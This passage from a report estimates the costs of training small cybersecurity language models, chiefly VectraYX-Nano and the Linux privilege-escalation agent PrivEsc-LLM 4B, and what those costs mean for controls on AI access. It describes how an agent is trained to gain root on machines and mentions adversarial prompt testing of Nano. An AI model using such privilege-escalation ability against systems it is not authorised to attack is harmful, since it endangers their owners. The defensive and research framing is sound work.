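# How cheaply small domain-specific language models can be trained, and what that means for controls on access to AI capabilities

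## What training costs are made of, and what access controls restrict

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The models behind products such as ChatGPT learn from text on almost every subject. A domain-specific language model is trained or adapted mainly for one field or task, such as cybersecurity, and can be very small. *VectraYX-Nano* (Santillana, 2026) describes a Spanish cybersecurity model with 42 million parameters, whose training text took about $25 of cloud computing to assemble. At the high end, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million.

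An access control is any measure that limits who can obtain or use a model's capabilities. For example, a company may keep the model's files on its own servers, or a government may attach legal duties to very large training runs. Such measures work only as long as the restricted capability is hard to get some other way, so it matters how much an outsider would have to pay for an equivalent model. That amount depends on which costs one counts and what one accepts as equivalent.

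### How developers train a language model

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; an English token averages about three quarters of a word. During training, the model predicts each next token. The training program measures the prediction's error, called the "loss", and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The parameters start as random numbers, but after enough repetitions the model produces grammatical text and a fair amount of correct information.

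The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large general corpus. Specialisation comes afterwards. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, a study from Apple, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) describe the usual recipe as pretraining on all the data, then training further on a smaller, better selection. They note that the second stage often takes only about 20% of the training time. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

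LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in the Apple study works with vectors of 2,048 numbers, so a typical square table inside it holds 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, parameters. LoRA keeps that table fixed and trains two smaller ones, for example 2,048 × 16 and 16 × 2,048, whose product is added to the original. The two smaller tables hold 65,536 parameters in total, 1.6% as many as the original. This mainly saves memory, which lets people fine-tune fairly large models on a single chip.

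Parameters are also called weights, and an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and fine-tune. People who fine-tune such a model don't pay for its pretraining, because the developer already has.

### From arithmetic to dollars

Training compute is a count of FLOP, single arithmetic operations. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again, another 4. Hence the standard rule of thumb:

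training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Chips have a peak speed, in FLOP per second, which they never sustain, because they spend part of their time moving data about and waiting for it. The share of the peak that goes into useful arithmetic is the utilisation. Cloud companies bill in GPU-hours, one accelerator chip for one hour, so two more steps lead to a price:

GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

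cost = GPU-hours × price per hour

Figures published by Seto and colleagues can be used to test the rule. Training their 1.3-billion-parameter model on roughly 100 billion tokens took around 1,000 hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. The rule gives 6 × 1.3 billion × 100 billion, or 7.8 × 10^20 FLOP. A thousand hours is 3.6 million seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 217 trillion FLOP per second. Nvidia rates the fast version of the H100 at about 990 trillion for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, which makes the utilisation 22%. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model took about 2,200 hours on the same amount of text, and the same calculation gives 21%. The rule therefore holds up well across the two sizes, but it does not supply the utilisation itself. Well-tuned large runs reach around 40%, so an estimate that assumes a figure can easily be out by a factor of two.

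At $2.29 per GPU-hour, the smaller run costs about $2,300.

The number of tokens matters as much here as the number of parameters, though people tend to quote only the parameters. The "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, expresses the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More text shrinks the last term, but the middle one stays where it is until somebody adds parameters. Spending a fixed budget to best effect works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, or some 26 billion tokens for a model of this size. Developers of strong small models go far past that point, since a small model is cheap to run afterwards. Seto and colleagues cite 4 to 30 trillion tokens for many of the best performing models, even those under 7 billion parameters.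 At 4 trillion tokens the 1.3-billion-parameter model would need 40,000 GPU-hours, about $92,000 at the same price, and at 30 trillion it would need close to $700,000. "Small" and "cheap" are different claims.

Fine-tuning is cheap because it uses few tokens. A hundred million tokens would be a generous set of examples, and training this model on them would take about one GPU-hour.

### What a GPU-hour costs

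Renting matters because most people cannot afford to buy the hardware, whereas a student who rents it pays only for the hours used. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, and that the training run used up one-twentieth of that value.

Three chips recur in low-cost training: the L4, a small card with 24 GB of memory; the A100, a data-centre chip from 2020; and the H100, its successor. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* and Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* give prices for chips rented on demand. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives prices for blocks of time that customers reserve and pay for in advance.

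| Provider, 2026 | L4 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runpod, December | $0.69 | $2.09–2.19 | $2.89–4.39 |
| Lambda, October | none listed | $1.99–2.79 | $3.29–4.29 |
| AWS, August | none listed | $1.48–2.21 | $4.72–5.19 |

The ranges reflect different versions of a chip, different memory sizes and, at AWS, different regions. Disk storage usually costs extra. In November Runpod also quoted a cheaper "community" tier, with H100s from $1.99 and A100s from $1.19. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* includes all three chips in the price of whole machines. It offers most of the company's GPUs at 60–91% off as "spot" capacity, which the company can take back at short notice, though the discount on H100 machines is smaller.

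Advertised prices also overstate what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour across 36 listings in mid-October, compared with $2.74 in an index of actual transactions.

Every current H100 list price in the table is above $2.29 an hour, which was an ordinary price at the start of the year. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, shows on-demand H100s at $2.20 to $3.00 in January 2026. The firm's composite index had fallen from $6.62 in late 2023 to about $2.80, but on-demand H100s sold out in February. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which launched an index of one-year H100 rentals that spring, reported prices up 40%. At AWS in Ohio, the price of an H100 rose from $3.93 an hour in March 2025 to $5.19 by August 2026.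 The $2,300 run would cost $4,390 on the fast version of the H100 at Runpod's December price. Because prices change this much, a dollar figure for a training run should include a date, and GPU-hours are a better basis for comparison.

A training run can cost more on a GPU with a lower hourly price. Nvidia rates the L4 at about 121 trillion FLOP per second, an eighth of the H100's speed. At equal utilisation, the same run would take about 8,200 L4-hours and cost about $5,650, though it might not fit in the card's memory. For a model with a few tens of millions of parameters, the difference in cost is trivial and an L4 is sufficient.

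### Run cost, project cost and reproduction cost

The figures so far are all run costs, meaning the price of the one training run that produced the finished model. The project cost also includes failed runs, experiments, data, evaluation and labour. The reproduction cost is what someone else must spend to obtain an equivalent model once the method is known. The reproduction cost is the relevant figure for judging an access control, but hardly anyone reports it.

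For four large models, GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development used between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final training run. Pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total cost. More recent figures suggest that the compute multiple can be higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compared research spending at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used less than half of the research compute at all three. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because a company's research compute includes basic research and data generation that are not tied to any single model. By either estimate, though, the cost of the final run is a poor guide to the total cost.

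Labour makes up a larger share of the cost of small models. Cottier and colleagues used $330,000 a year as the median cost of a researcher at a large AI company. That is about $6,300 a week, more than the whole 1.3-billion-parameter run costs at any of the H100 prices in the table. A student costs much less, and a student's own hours usually aren't billed, so a model "trained for $100" may well have taken someone months of work.

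Headlines report the cost of the training run because it is the lowest figure and the easiest to work out, requiring only the chip-hours and a price list. Other development costs are harder to estimate because few people record what they spend on abandoned experiments, and companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

The reproduction cost depends on how much the first developer published. Someone with the code, data and settings can skip most of the experiments and pay little more than the run cost, or less if chips have since become cheaper. If only a general description is available, they have to repeat much of that experimentation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies that follow the leaders still bear the cost of experiments despite what they learn from others, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spend far more compute on experiments than on final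 runs. This is good evidence about firms trying to build competitive new models, but it applies poorly to someone rerunning a published recipe for a small model, who may have almost nothing left to discover.

### What access controls restrict

Access controls act at different points between the chip factory and the user:

- A developer can withhold the weights, so that outsiders reach the model only through the developer's servers, or not at all.
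- It can offer vetted access to a hosted model, admitting only customers whose identity or purpose it has checked.
- Terms of use forbid certain purposes by contract, and the developer can close the accounts of people who break them.
- Compute thresholds attach legal duties to training above a set number of FLOP; the best known, 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act, is about 13,000 times the run worked out above.
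- Cloud customer checks oblige companies that rent out GPUs to find out who is renting them, much as banks must identify their depositors.
- Export controls bar the sale of advanced chips, and sometimes other technology, to particular countries or firms without a licence.
- Filtering the training data removes material on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the developer can publish the weights of a model that never learned it.

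Low training costs affect these measures differently. Thresholds and export controls restrict computing power, but a run of a few hundred GPU-hours needs very little. Withheld weights and vetted access protect one particular model, so a cheap substitute undermines them only if it can do what that model does. When a subject has been filtered out of the training data, the relevant cost is that of fine-tuning the published model to teach it that subject.

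How capable a cheaply trained model is depends on what its developer started with. Someone who pretrains a small model from scratch for a few thousand dollars has done all the training independently, but the model has the limits that the Chinchilla formula implies for its size. Someone who fine-tunes a strong open-weight model for the price of an evening's GPU rental may end up with something far more capable, because the original developer paid for most of the training. Neither budget is enough to train a model that matches the best closed ones. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year, on course for about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Waiting might close the gap, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* argues that abilities which appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available, without restrictions,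 in less than a year. The outsider would then spend little because another developer had trained and released a model that caught up.

A price of $29 or $121 therefore settles little until one knows what exactly the money reproduced.

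## VectraYX-Nano: a Spanish cybersecurity model trained for 29 dollars

Juan Santillana, an engineer at the software company Globant, built VectraYX-Nano alone. It is meant for security teams in Latin America, who otherwise have to choose between English-only security models, general-purpose Spanish models, and closed models that run on someone else's servers. Santillana puts the cost of reproducing it at about $29 and concludes that a master's or doctoral student could replicate the work without a university's GPUs. He published enough detail for outsiders to check the claim.

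### How Santillana built the model

The model has 41.95 million parameters, and its training text totals about 170 million tokens. Collecting and translating the text took two days on eight rented virtual machines. Almost half of it is Spanish Wikipedia articles that passed a security keyword filter, and nearly a quarter is film and television subtitles. The rest includes penetration-testing manuals, an archive of published exploits, and records from the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known software flaws under identifiers called CVE numbers. A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, translated material that existed only in English and mistranslated roughly 5–10% of the long technical passages.

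Version 1 of the model learned from technical text alone. When a user typed "hola", it replied with an analysis of a vulnerability, and three rounds of fine-tuning on conversation did not fix this. Santillana concluded that a model this small has to learn to chat before it learns about security, so he divided pretraining into three phases. Phase one uses only subtitles and conversations. Phase two is three quarters technical text and one quarter conversation. Phase three is 70% manuals and exploit records, 20% technical text and 10% conversation. Mixing earlier material back in is called replay, and it helps a model keep old abilities as it learns new ones.

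The last stage was fine-tuning, on examples that included 13,000 general conversations, 4,030 questions and answers about vulnerabilities, and several thousand tool calls. A tool call is a short structured message that asks another program to do something, such as look up a CVE number. Santillana used the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to outside programs. This design makes sense because new vulnerabilities appear every day and 42 million parameters can't hold the whole database, so the model should learn when to look things up.

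### The compute and the bill

Pretraining took 1,000, 1,221 and 1,298 steps in the three phases, and each step processed 131,072 tokens. That gives

3,519 × 131,072 ≈ 461 million tokens

6 × 41.95 million × 461 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP

The 1.3-billion-parameter run worked out in the previous section used about 6,700 times as much compute as VectraYX-Nano, and the European Union's threshold is about 86 million times VectraYX-Nano's compute.

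These numbers are consistent with the reported cost. Santillana's rented L4 processed about 40,850 tokens a second, so 461 million tokens would take 3.1 hours. Fine-tuning took another 45 minutes, bringing the total to just under the four hours he reports. His separate timings for the three phases add up to less than two hours, which doesn't fit the measured speed. At that speed the chip averaged about 10 trillion FLOP per second, or 8.5% of its rated peak. Santillana gives GPU utilisation as 99–100%, but that figure normally measures how much of the time a chip is busy, and a busy chip can still run far below its peak. *Google Cloud GPU rental pricing* (2026) lists the L4 at $0.71 an hour in June, so four hours would cost $2.84 before storage, less than his figure of $4.

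Adding $25 for the corpus to the $4 gives the $29, but that pays for version 2. Santillana recommends version 7, which uses a different fine-tuning mix and which he prices at about $5 per seed. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and repeating a run with several seeds shows how much of the result is luck. Each seed took eight hours on a T4, an older and slower chip. His nine full retrainings of other versions took the same time on average, so the $5 probably covers full training and replaces the $4. A copy of version 7 therefore costs between $30 and $34.

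The whole project cost a good deal more:

| Item | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the corpus | 2 days, eight machines | $25 |
| Version 2, original run | 4 L4-hours | $4 |
| Nine retrainings of versions 2, 4 and 6 | 72 T4-hours | $45 |
| Version 7, four seeds | 32 T4-hours | $20 |
| Versions 8 to 15, mostly with longer pretraining | 16 A10G-hours | $19 |
| A 260-million-parameter model | 11 A10G-hours | $11 |
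| Tests of different amounts of replay | 5 L4-hours | $5 |
| Total | | $129 |

The table counts each item once, though several appear more than once in the paper, and it is still incomplete. Santillana's *VectraYX* (2026), the repository that accompanies the paper, lists $12 for three full runs where the table includes only one, and about $1.50 for each LoRA run, of which the paper reports at least eight. Including those runs brings the total to about $150. GPU spending alone is more than 20 times the cost of the final run, compared with an estimated 1.2 to 4 times for the large models in the previous section. The higher multiple isn't surprising, since someone who can repeat a run for $5 will repeat it often.

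Nobody has priced the failed version 1, or versions 16 and 17, which Santillana's *VectraYX-Nano v14 (Experimental)* describes as unsuccessful and unreleased. The total in the table also leaves out labour. At the researcher's salary used in the previous section, one working day costs about $1,270, ten times that total.

Such omissions are normal. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 140 papers with what their first authors reported in a survey for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, and 46% had used more GPUs than their paper stated. Some explained that they had left experiments out of the final version. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs. Santillana's accounts are unusually open by that standard.

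Santillana's token counts are less reliable than his bills. He gives about 850 million pretraining tokens for version 7, although it went through the same three phases as version 2, which used 461 million. He calls 850 million about half of the Chinchilla optimum, but at 20 tokens per parameter the optimum is 839 million. The paper gives 1.7 billion tokens for version 10, while the page for version 14, which builds on version 10, gives 894 million. In both cases the larger number is a little under twice the smaller one, which suggests a doubling error.

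The discrepancy affects one of the paper's main findings. Santillana reports that pretraining past the Chinchilla optimum destroys the model's ability to call tools, because the score fell to zero in version 8 and later fine-tuning only partly restored it. If the lower counts are right, those models had reached the optimum but not passed it. Each model's result also comes from a single run.

### What the model can do

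No established benchmark exists for cybersecurity in Spanish, so Santillana wrote one with five tests, each scored from 0 to 1. The table leaves out his threat-classification test, which didn't work properly.

| Model | Parameters | Vulnerability keywords | Command names | Tool selection | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, version 2 | 42 million | 0.226 | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.775 |
| Nano, version 7 | 42 million | 0.332 | not reported | 0.230 | 0.725 |
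| SmolLM2, untuned | 135 million | 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.800 |
| SmolLM2, fine-tuned | 135 million | 0.334 | 0.143 | 0.160 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 7 billion | 0.335 | 0.686 | 0.880 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.615 | 0.631 |

In the keyword test, a model summarizes a vulnerability and is scored on how many expected words appear in the summary. Version 7, both fine-tuned outside models, and GPT-4o (a 2024 OpenAI model) all score within 0.003 of one another. Since the test can't distinguish a 42-million-parameter model from GPT-4o, it probably measures something shallow. A model can also earn part of the score by repeating the CVE number from the question.

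Tool selection, which requires the model to call the right tool out of five, is closer to what an analyst would want. A program that always issued a valid call but picked the tool at random would average 0.20, so version 7's score of 0.230 is very modest. Version 7 does at least issue calls in the required form, which version 2 never did. Santillana attributes version 2's failure to seeing too few tool calls in fine-tuning, one for every 211 other examples, against one in 21 for version 7. Those ratios don't match his own counts. Version 2's mix had 6,327 tool calls among 62,513 examples, about one in ten, and version 7's had 2,801 alongside some 17,200 others, about one to six. Version 7 used a smaller, curated set of tool calls, and their quality may matter as much as their share.

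The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.880 on the same test. Santillana trained it on what he describes as the same fine-tuning corpus, in about six hours on an L4. That is $4.26 of GPU time at the June price, so for about what the Nano run cost, he got a far better model by adapting one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The chat test is pass or fail, and one person graded it. An untuned SmolLM2, from the AI company Hugging Face, passes 80% of the time, so a score near that is no evidence that Santillana's training worked. He points out that Nano beats GPT-4o here, but the two models appear to have been tested on different sets of prompts. According to the paper, the test has 314 prompts. That makes a score of 0.800 impossible, because 251 passes give 0.799 and 252 give 0.803. The reported scores of 0.700 and 0.900 are impossible too. All three are possible with ten prompts, which is the size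 of the chat test in *VectraYX*. The command scores show the same pattern. Those for Santillana's own models are all multiples of 1/35, and the repository has 35 command prompts, while the paper reports 100. Only GPT-4o's scores are consistent with tests of 314 and 100 prompts.

So he seems to have tested GPT-4o on the new questions and the other models on the old ones, which leaves the claim about GPT-4o unsupported. The gap between Nano and Qwen remains. If he tested both on the repository's 25 tool questions, Qwen got 22 right and Nano about six.

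Small test sets also weaken the most interesting result in the paper. Santillana compared three choices of text for phase one, with four seeds each. Subtitles gave a worse loss in the later phases than ordinary web text but a better average chat score, apparently because they are closer to how people talk. His claim that the ranking of the three held for every seed is not quite right. Subtitles never did worse than either alternative, but they tied in three of the eight comparisons, and the other two options swapped places under two of the seeds. With ten prompts, each of these differences amounts to one or two answers. The idea that subtitles improve chat is plausible and cheap to test again.

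Santillana discloses that a bug made Nano's threat classification score of 0.20 meaningless. The test program looked for each question under the wrong label and sent the model an empty prompt. But an empty prompt can't explain how Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.815 on the same test. Either he ran the larger models with a different version of the program, or the bug doesn't fully explain the results. The same bug gave every model zero on a set of questions about Latin American terms, so the regional knowledge he wanted to build in remains unmeasured. On the page for version 14, he warns that the model invents facts about Latin American institutions.

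Santillana also ran 499 adversarial prompts, including attempts to steal data and get round restrictions. The model explicitly refused about three of them, and a keyword filter flagged 17–21% of the responses as compliant, though he found that these lacked operational detail. The model never issued a dangerous command as a tool call, but this is weak evidence of safety. One of the two models he tested had scored zero on tool selection, so it could hardly have issued a dangerous call, and the other had scored only 0.220. He did no refusal training, and sensibly advises users to put the safeguards in the software that executes the calls.

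### CyberSLM, GhostLM and a larger attempt

Other people have trained security models from scratch on similar budgets, with similar results. *CyberSLM-base* has 33.5 million parameters and was trained on 786 million tokens, which works out at 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, a little more than Nano. The run took 71 minutes on one A100, which would cost $4.34 at Google's June price of $3.67 an hour. That excludes at least one earlier run, which the developer released as *CyberSLM-33M-Base*. The weights are public, but the training data isn't, and the developer claims no benchmark results. According to the notes for the chat version, *CyberSLM-instruct*, the model learned what a good answer looks like but often gets the content wrong. It can explain what a firewall is, but it defined a buffer overflow, a common type of memory error, as "a type of buffer overflow". Six of its eight test answers ran until they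 hit the length limit.

GhostLM is a series of small models by Joe Munene. *GhostLM chat (v0.9)* has 81 million parameters and scored 28.9% on 2,500 multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence, where guessing would get 25%. It answered one of 50 fact-recall questions correctly, and Munene suspects that was luck. An earlier version scored higher, 36.9%, on a multiple-choice test, but Munene gives a figure of 85–95% for frontier models on the same questions. He trained *ghost-small-gen*, which has 45 million parameters, on a Mac, so he had no cloud bill.

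Munene's next model, with about 360 million parameters, is waiting for rented GPUs. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, at the H100 speed from the previous section, would take about 20 hours and cost under $60 at the lowest December price. Matching the best models of that size would take far more text. Still, even a small bill can evidently delay a project that one person pays for.

Spending more money doesn't quickly fix the problem either. *nanochat-sec* describes a 1.68-billion-parameter security model that cost about $150, took six hours to train on eight H100s, and used several hundred times Nano's compute. The model was right 51% of the time when asked whether a piece of code contained a vulnerability. When asked about Log4Shell, a notorious 2021 flaw in the logging software Log4j, it attributed the flaw to an unrelated library once and to the Linux kernel another time, in the same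 confident tone.

None of these models is a threat to an access control, because none can do the work of the models that companies restrict.

### Could a student reproduce it?

Santillana argues that a student can replicate the work because the model costs $29 to reproduce. This follows only if the $29 covers everything the student must buy and anything they need that isn't for sale is public. It also requires that a lack of GPUs was what had been stopping students, and that a new training run gives roughly the same results as the published one.

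The $29 price is accurate to within about $5 if it covers training one model. But most of the paper's findings are comparisons between runs, and repeating those would cost closer to the full $130 to $150.

The missing training data is a bigger gap. Santillana has released the code, settings and tool calls used for version 7, but only instructions for building the full pretraining corpus. Part of that corpus came from a database he had long maintained in-house, with 50,601 vulnerability records already translated into Spanish and 27,121 exploit entries. The database supplied only about 7% of the training text, but all 4,030 of the vulnerability questions and answers. A student could translate the records again from the public American database, but the $25 doesn't cover that work. Someone who only wants to use the model can download the trained weights, which Santillana also offers.

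The best-known evidence on academics' access to GPUs is an April 2024 survey reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). It covered 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students. Of these, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and only 17% pretrained models of under a billion parameters. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, which is far more than Nano needs. One of the gaming cards common in the survey, with as much memory as an L4, should be able to train it within a day. These researchers therefore don't need a training run as cheap as Santillana's, and $29 would not pay for the models they do want to train. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that Pythia-160M, an open research model only four times the size of Nano, would take 14 days to train on an A100, because its developers used about 300 billion tokens.

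The argument is stronger for people with fewer resources. For someone at a small college, a $4 run on a rented chip is a real opportunity. *Bangladesh AI Readiness*, a 2026 study of academia, industry and government, includes a student who couldn't finish a project on time for lack of a decent computer, and a lecturer who considers most of the department's PCs too old for modern deep learning. A US educator makes the same complaint in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025): "we just don't have the GPU access." Shared national systems are supposed to help, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of these systems' users and three quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023.

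Another expert in the US report says that GPU clusters are no use without somebody who knows how to run them. The developer of *nanochat-sec* learned this after renting spot capacity. The provider took it back four hours into the run, and the developer lost all progress.

Whether a new run matches the published one depends heavily on the seed. Version 2's keyword score ranges from 0.168 to 0.335 across four seeds. For the 260-million-parameter model, *VectraYX* tells users to expect a tool-selection score of about 0.58 with seed 42 after LoRA fine-tuning, but its list of scores shows 0.100 in that seed's position. A student who got either score would struggle to tell whether the replication had succeeded.

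Santillana is right that a student can afford to train a model like this one. Replicating his work is harder than he suggests, and the main obstacles are missing data and noisy tests, which cheaper GPUs won't fix.

### What a model this small is good for

Santillana argues for Nano on privacy grounds. Latin American security teams handle classified incident reports and customer data that cannot leave their networks, so they cannot use a model on an American company's servers. Nano shrinks to about 20 megabytes, and Santillana measured 6–10 tokens a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a credit card. But his page for version 14 warns that the shrunken files currently produce garbage in llama.cpp, the usual program for running models on ordinary machines, because the program mishandles a feature of the architecture. According to the paper, every version of Nano has that same architecture.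 The full-size model runs correctly in PyTorch, the standard research software.

Privacy is a reason to use open weights, but it doesn't by itself favour training from scratch. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B takes up about 5 gigabytes, so it too can run on an ordinary office computer inside an organisation's network, and it is much better at choosing tools. Any small team working in Spanish can also build on the open models that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained with Spanish in mind. According to *ALIA 40b*, training used 256 GPUs for the 2-billion-parameter model and up to 2,048 for the largest, which is more than a small team could pay for.

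Auditing is a stronger reason to train a model from scratch. The developer can then know every document the model learned from, whereas nobody outside Alibaba can know this about Qwen. Nano is still only partly independent of Qwen, because a Qwen model translated some of Nano's training text.

The best use for runs this cheap is probably research. At $5 each, a student can change one ingredient and train a dozen models to see the effect, as Santillana did with his subtitles. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field suffers when small groups can't afford such experiments, and give the example of CLIP, an influential 2021 model that links images with text. Researchers at first credited much of CLIP's success to its training objective, and it took about three years for more controlled experiments to show that they had overrated it.

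## PrivEsc-LLM 4B: an open model adapted to a security task for 121 dollars

Santillana got much better tool calling from a model that Alibaba had already trained than from the one he trained himself. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) also started from an Alibaba model, the open-weight Qwen3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters. In *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards*, they trained it to do one security task almost as reliably as Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic. They put the cost of training the resulting model, PrivEsc-LLM 4B, at $121.08.

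The model's task is privilege escalation on Linux, in which someone with an ordinary account on a computer tries to gain the rights of its administrator, known as "root". Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems, do this to find badly configured machines, and intruders do it once they have broken in. The task suits automated training because a program can check whether the model has gained root access.

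### How the training works

PrivEsc-LLM is an agent, meaning it acts through other software. It issues a command, a program runs it on a test machine inside an isolated container, and the model reads the output before choosing its next command. Each call to the model counts as one round.

Normann and colleagues built ten generators of practice machines. Each produces many variants of a known type of misconfiguration, with different usernames, passwords and file locations. They kept the values used in the final test out of the generators so that the model could not pass by remembering them.

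The first training stage is imitation. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, acted as the teacher and worked through practice machines. Normann and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, the student, on 2,000 transcripts, or "traces", of the teacher's successful attempts. They compared six kinds of trace. The student succeeded on 51.4% of new practice machines when the teacher had the solution in advance and the traces left out its reasoning, and on 73.2% when the teacher had no hints and the traces kept its full reasoning. A teacher given the solution probably skips the searching that the student most needs to learn.

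The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts. At each training step it makes 80 attempts, eight per machine. The environment checks whether each attempt reached root and scores it, with a small bonus for finishing quickly, so no person or second model has to judge the work. Training then makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

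Normann and colleagues tried four scoring formulas, and the model's best result under each was between 87% and 90% on practice machines. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so those differences are too small to mean much. Under one formula, the model peaked at 90% but had fallen to 75% by the end of training. The released model is a copy saved at step 300 of a planned 1,000.

Both stages used LoRA to train 17.75 million parameters, 0.44% as many as the original model has. These parameters fit in a file of about 68 megabytes.

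### How well it does

The test has 12 scenarios that Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2026) built for *LLMs as Hackers*. Each model tried each scenario ten times, with up to 60 rounds per attempt. The table counts the attempts that succeeded within the first 20 rounds.

| Model | Weights | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | open | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | open | 30.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | open | 40.8% |
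| Qwen3 14B, with reasoning | open | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, after fine-tuning | open | 79.2% |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B | open | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, and practice added another 14 points. Within five rounds, PrivEsc-LLM had succeeded in 78.3% of its runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude. In a later set of 240 runs with the same instructions, PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in 90.0%, so its true success rate is probably a little over 90%.

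Small models have improved a lot on this task. In their original study, Happe and colleagues found that Llama 3 exploited between none and a third of the vulnerabilities, while GPT-4-Turbo exploited 33–83%, depending on how much help it had. They reported a rate of 75% for professional human testing, but that figure isn't a fair benchmark for PrivEsc-LLM because the human work had different time limits and tools.

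For access controls, the most important row in the table is that of the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Anyone can download its weights, and it already did this job almost perfectly. The $121 training run therefore moved an ability that was already public from a large open model into one small enough for a gaming card.

The model is cheap to use because it is small. Normann and colleagues estimate that each success costs $0.00213 on their own hardware and $0.1759 through Claude, which is 83 times as much. The local figure covers electricity and a share of the price of a $2,700 computer, assuming it is in use half the time for three years. On those assumptions, the savings cover the cost of training after about 700 successes.

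Claude is an expensive comparison, however. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher for PrivEsc-LLM, cost $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written, four to nine times what PrivEsc-LLM costs to run. If the two models needed about as many tokens per success, training a replacement would save money over renting the teacher only after 7,000 to 17,000 successes. For most users, the better reason to train one is to keep data on their own machines.

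### Rebuilding the bill

Nobody paid $121.08. The experiments ran on an Austrian research cluster, and Normann and colleagues applied a cloud company's price of $2.29 per H100-hour to the time that four chips had spent on the work:

6,007 seconds of fine-tuning + 41,579 seconds of reinforcement learning = 47,586 seconds

47,586 × 4 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 52.9 GPU-hours

52.9 × $2.29 ≈ $121

The arithmetic is right. At Runpod's December prices the same hours would cost between $153 and $232.

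The $121 excludes the cost of collecting the traces, tuning the settings, comparing alternatives and testing the result. It also covers the run only up to step 300, when the selected copy was saved, although the full run was more than three times as long. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, put the cost of a complete 1,000-step run and its fine-tuning at $269.

Most of what is missing can be estimated from the recorded times. Each step of reinforcement learning took about 139 seconds on the four chips. The table assumes that the other runs went at the same speed and that training with each of the four scoring formulas lasted the full 1,000 steps.

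| Item | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fine-tuning run | 7 | $15 |
| Selected reinforcement learning run, to step 300 | 46 | $106 |
| Rest of that run, to step 1,000 (estimate) | 108 | $247 |
| Three other scoring formulas (estimate) | 462 | $1,058 |
| Five learning rates, 200 steps each (estimate) | 154 | $353 |
| Other fine-tuning runs (estimate) | 87 | $199 |
| Total | 864 | $1,978 |

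The four full scoring experiments account for about $1,400 of this. Collecting the traces probably cost only tens of dollars at DeepSeek's prices, even though an agent rereads its transcript at every round, because the 2,000 transcripts contain only about 17.5 million tokens. Salaries would be far larger than all these costs combined.

The project's computing therefore cost around 16 times the advertised figure, a multiple similar to Santillana's. Normann and colleagues published the traces, settings and code, so someone repeating the work can avoid nearly all of that cost. Anyone who only wants the model can download it without spending even the $121. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the cost of training no longer limits who can have them.

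### What the model inherited

The training run used very little computing power. Even at the H100's rated peak of 990 trillion operations a second, four chips could have performed no more than this in the two stages together:

4 × 47,586 × 990 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

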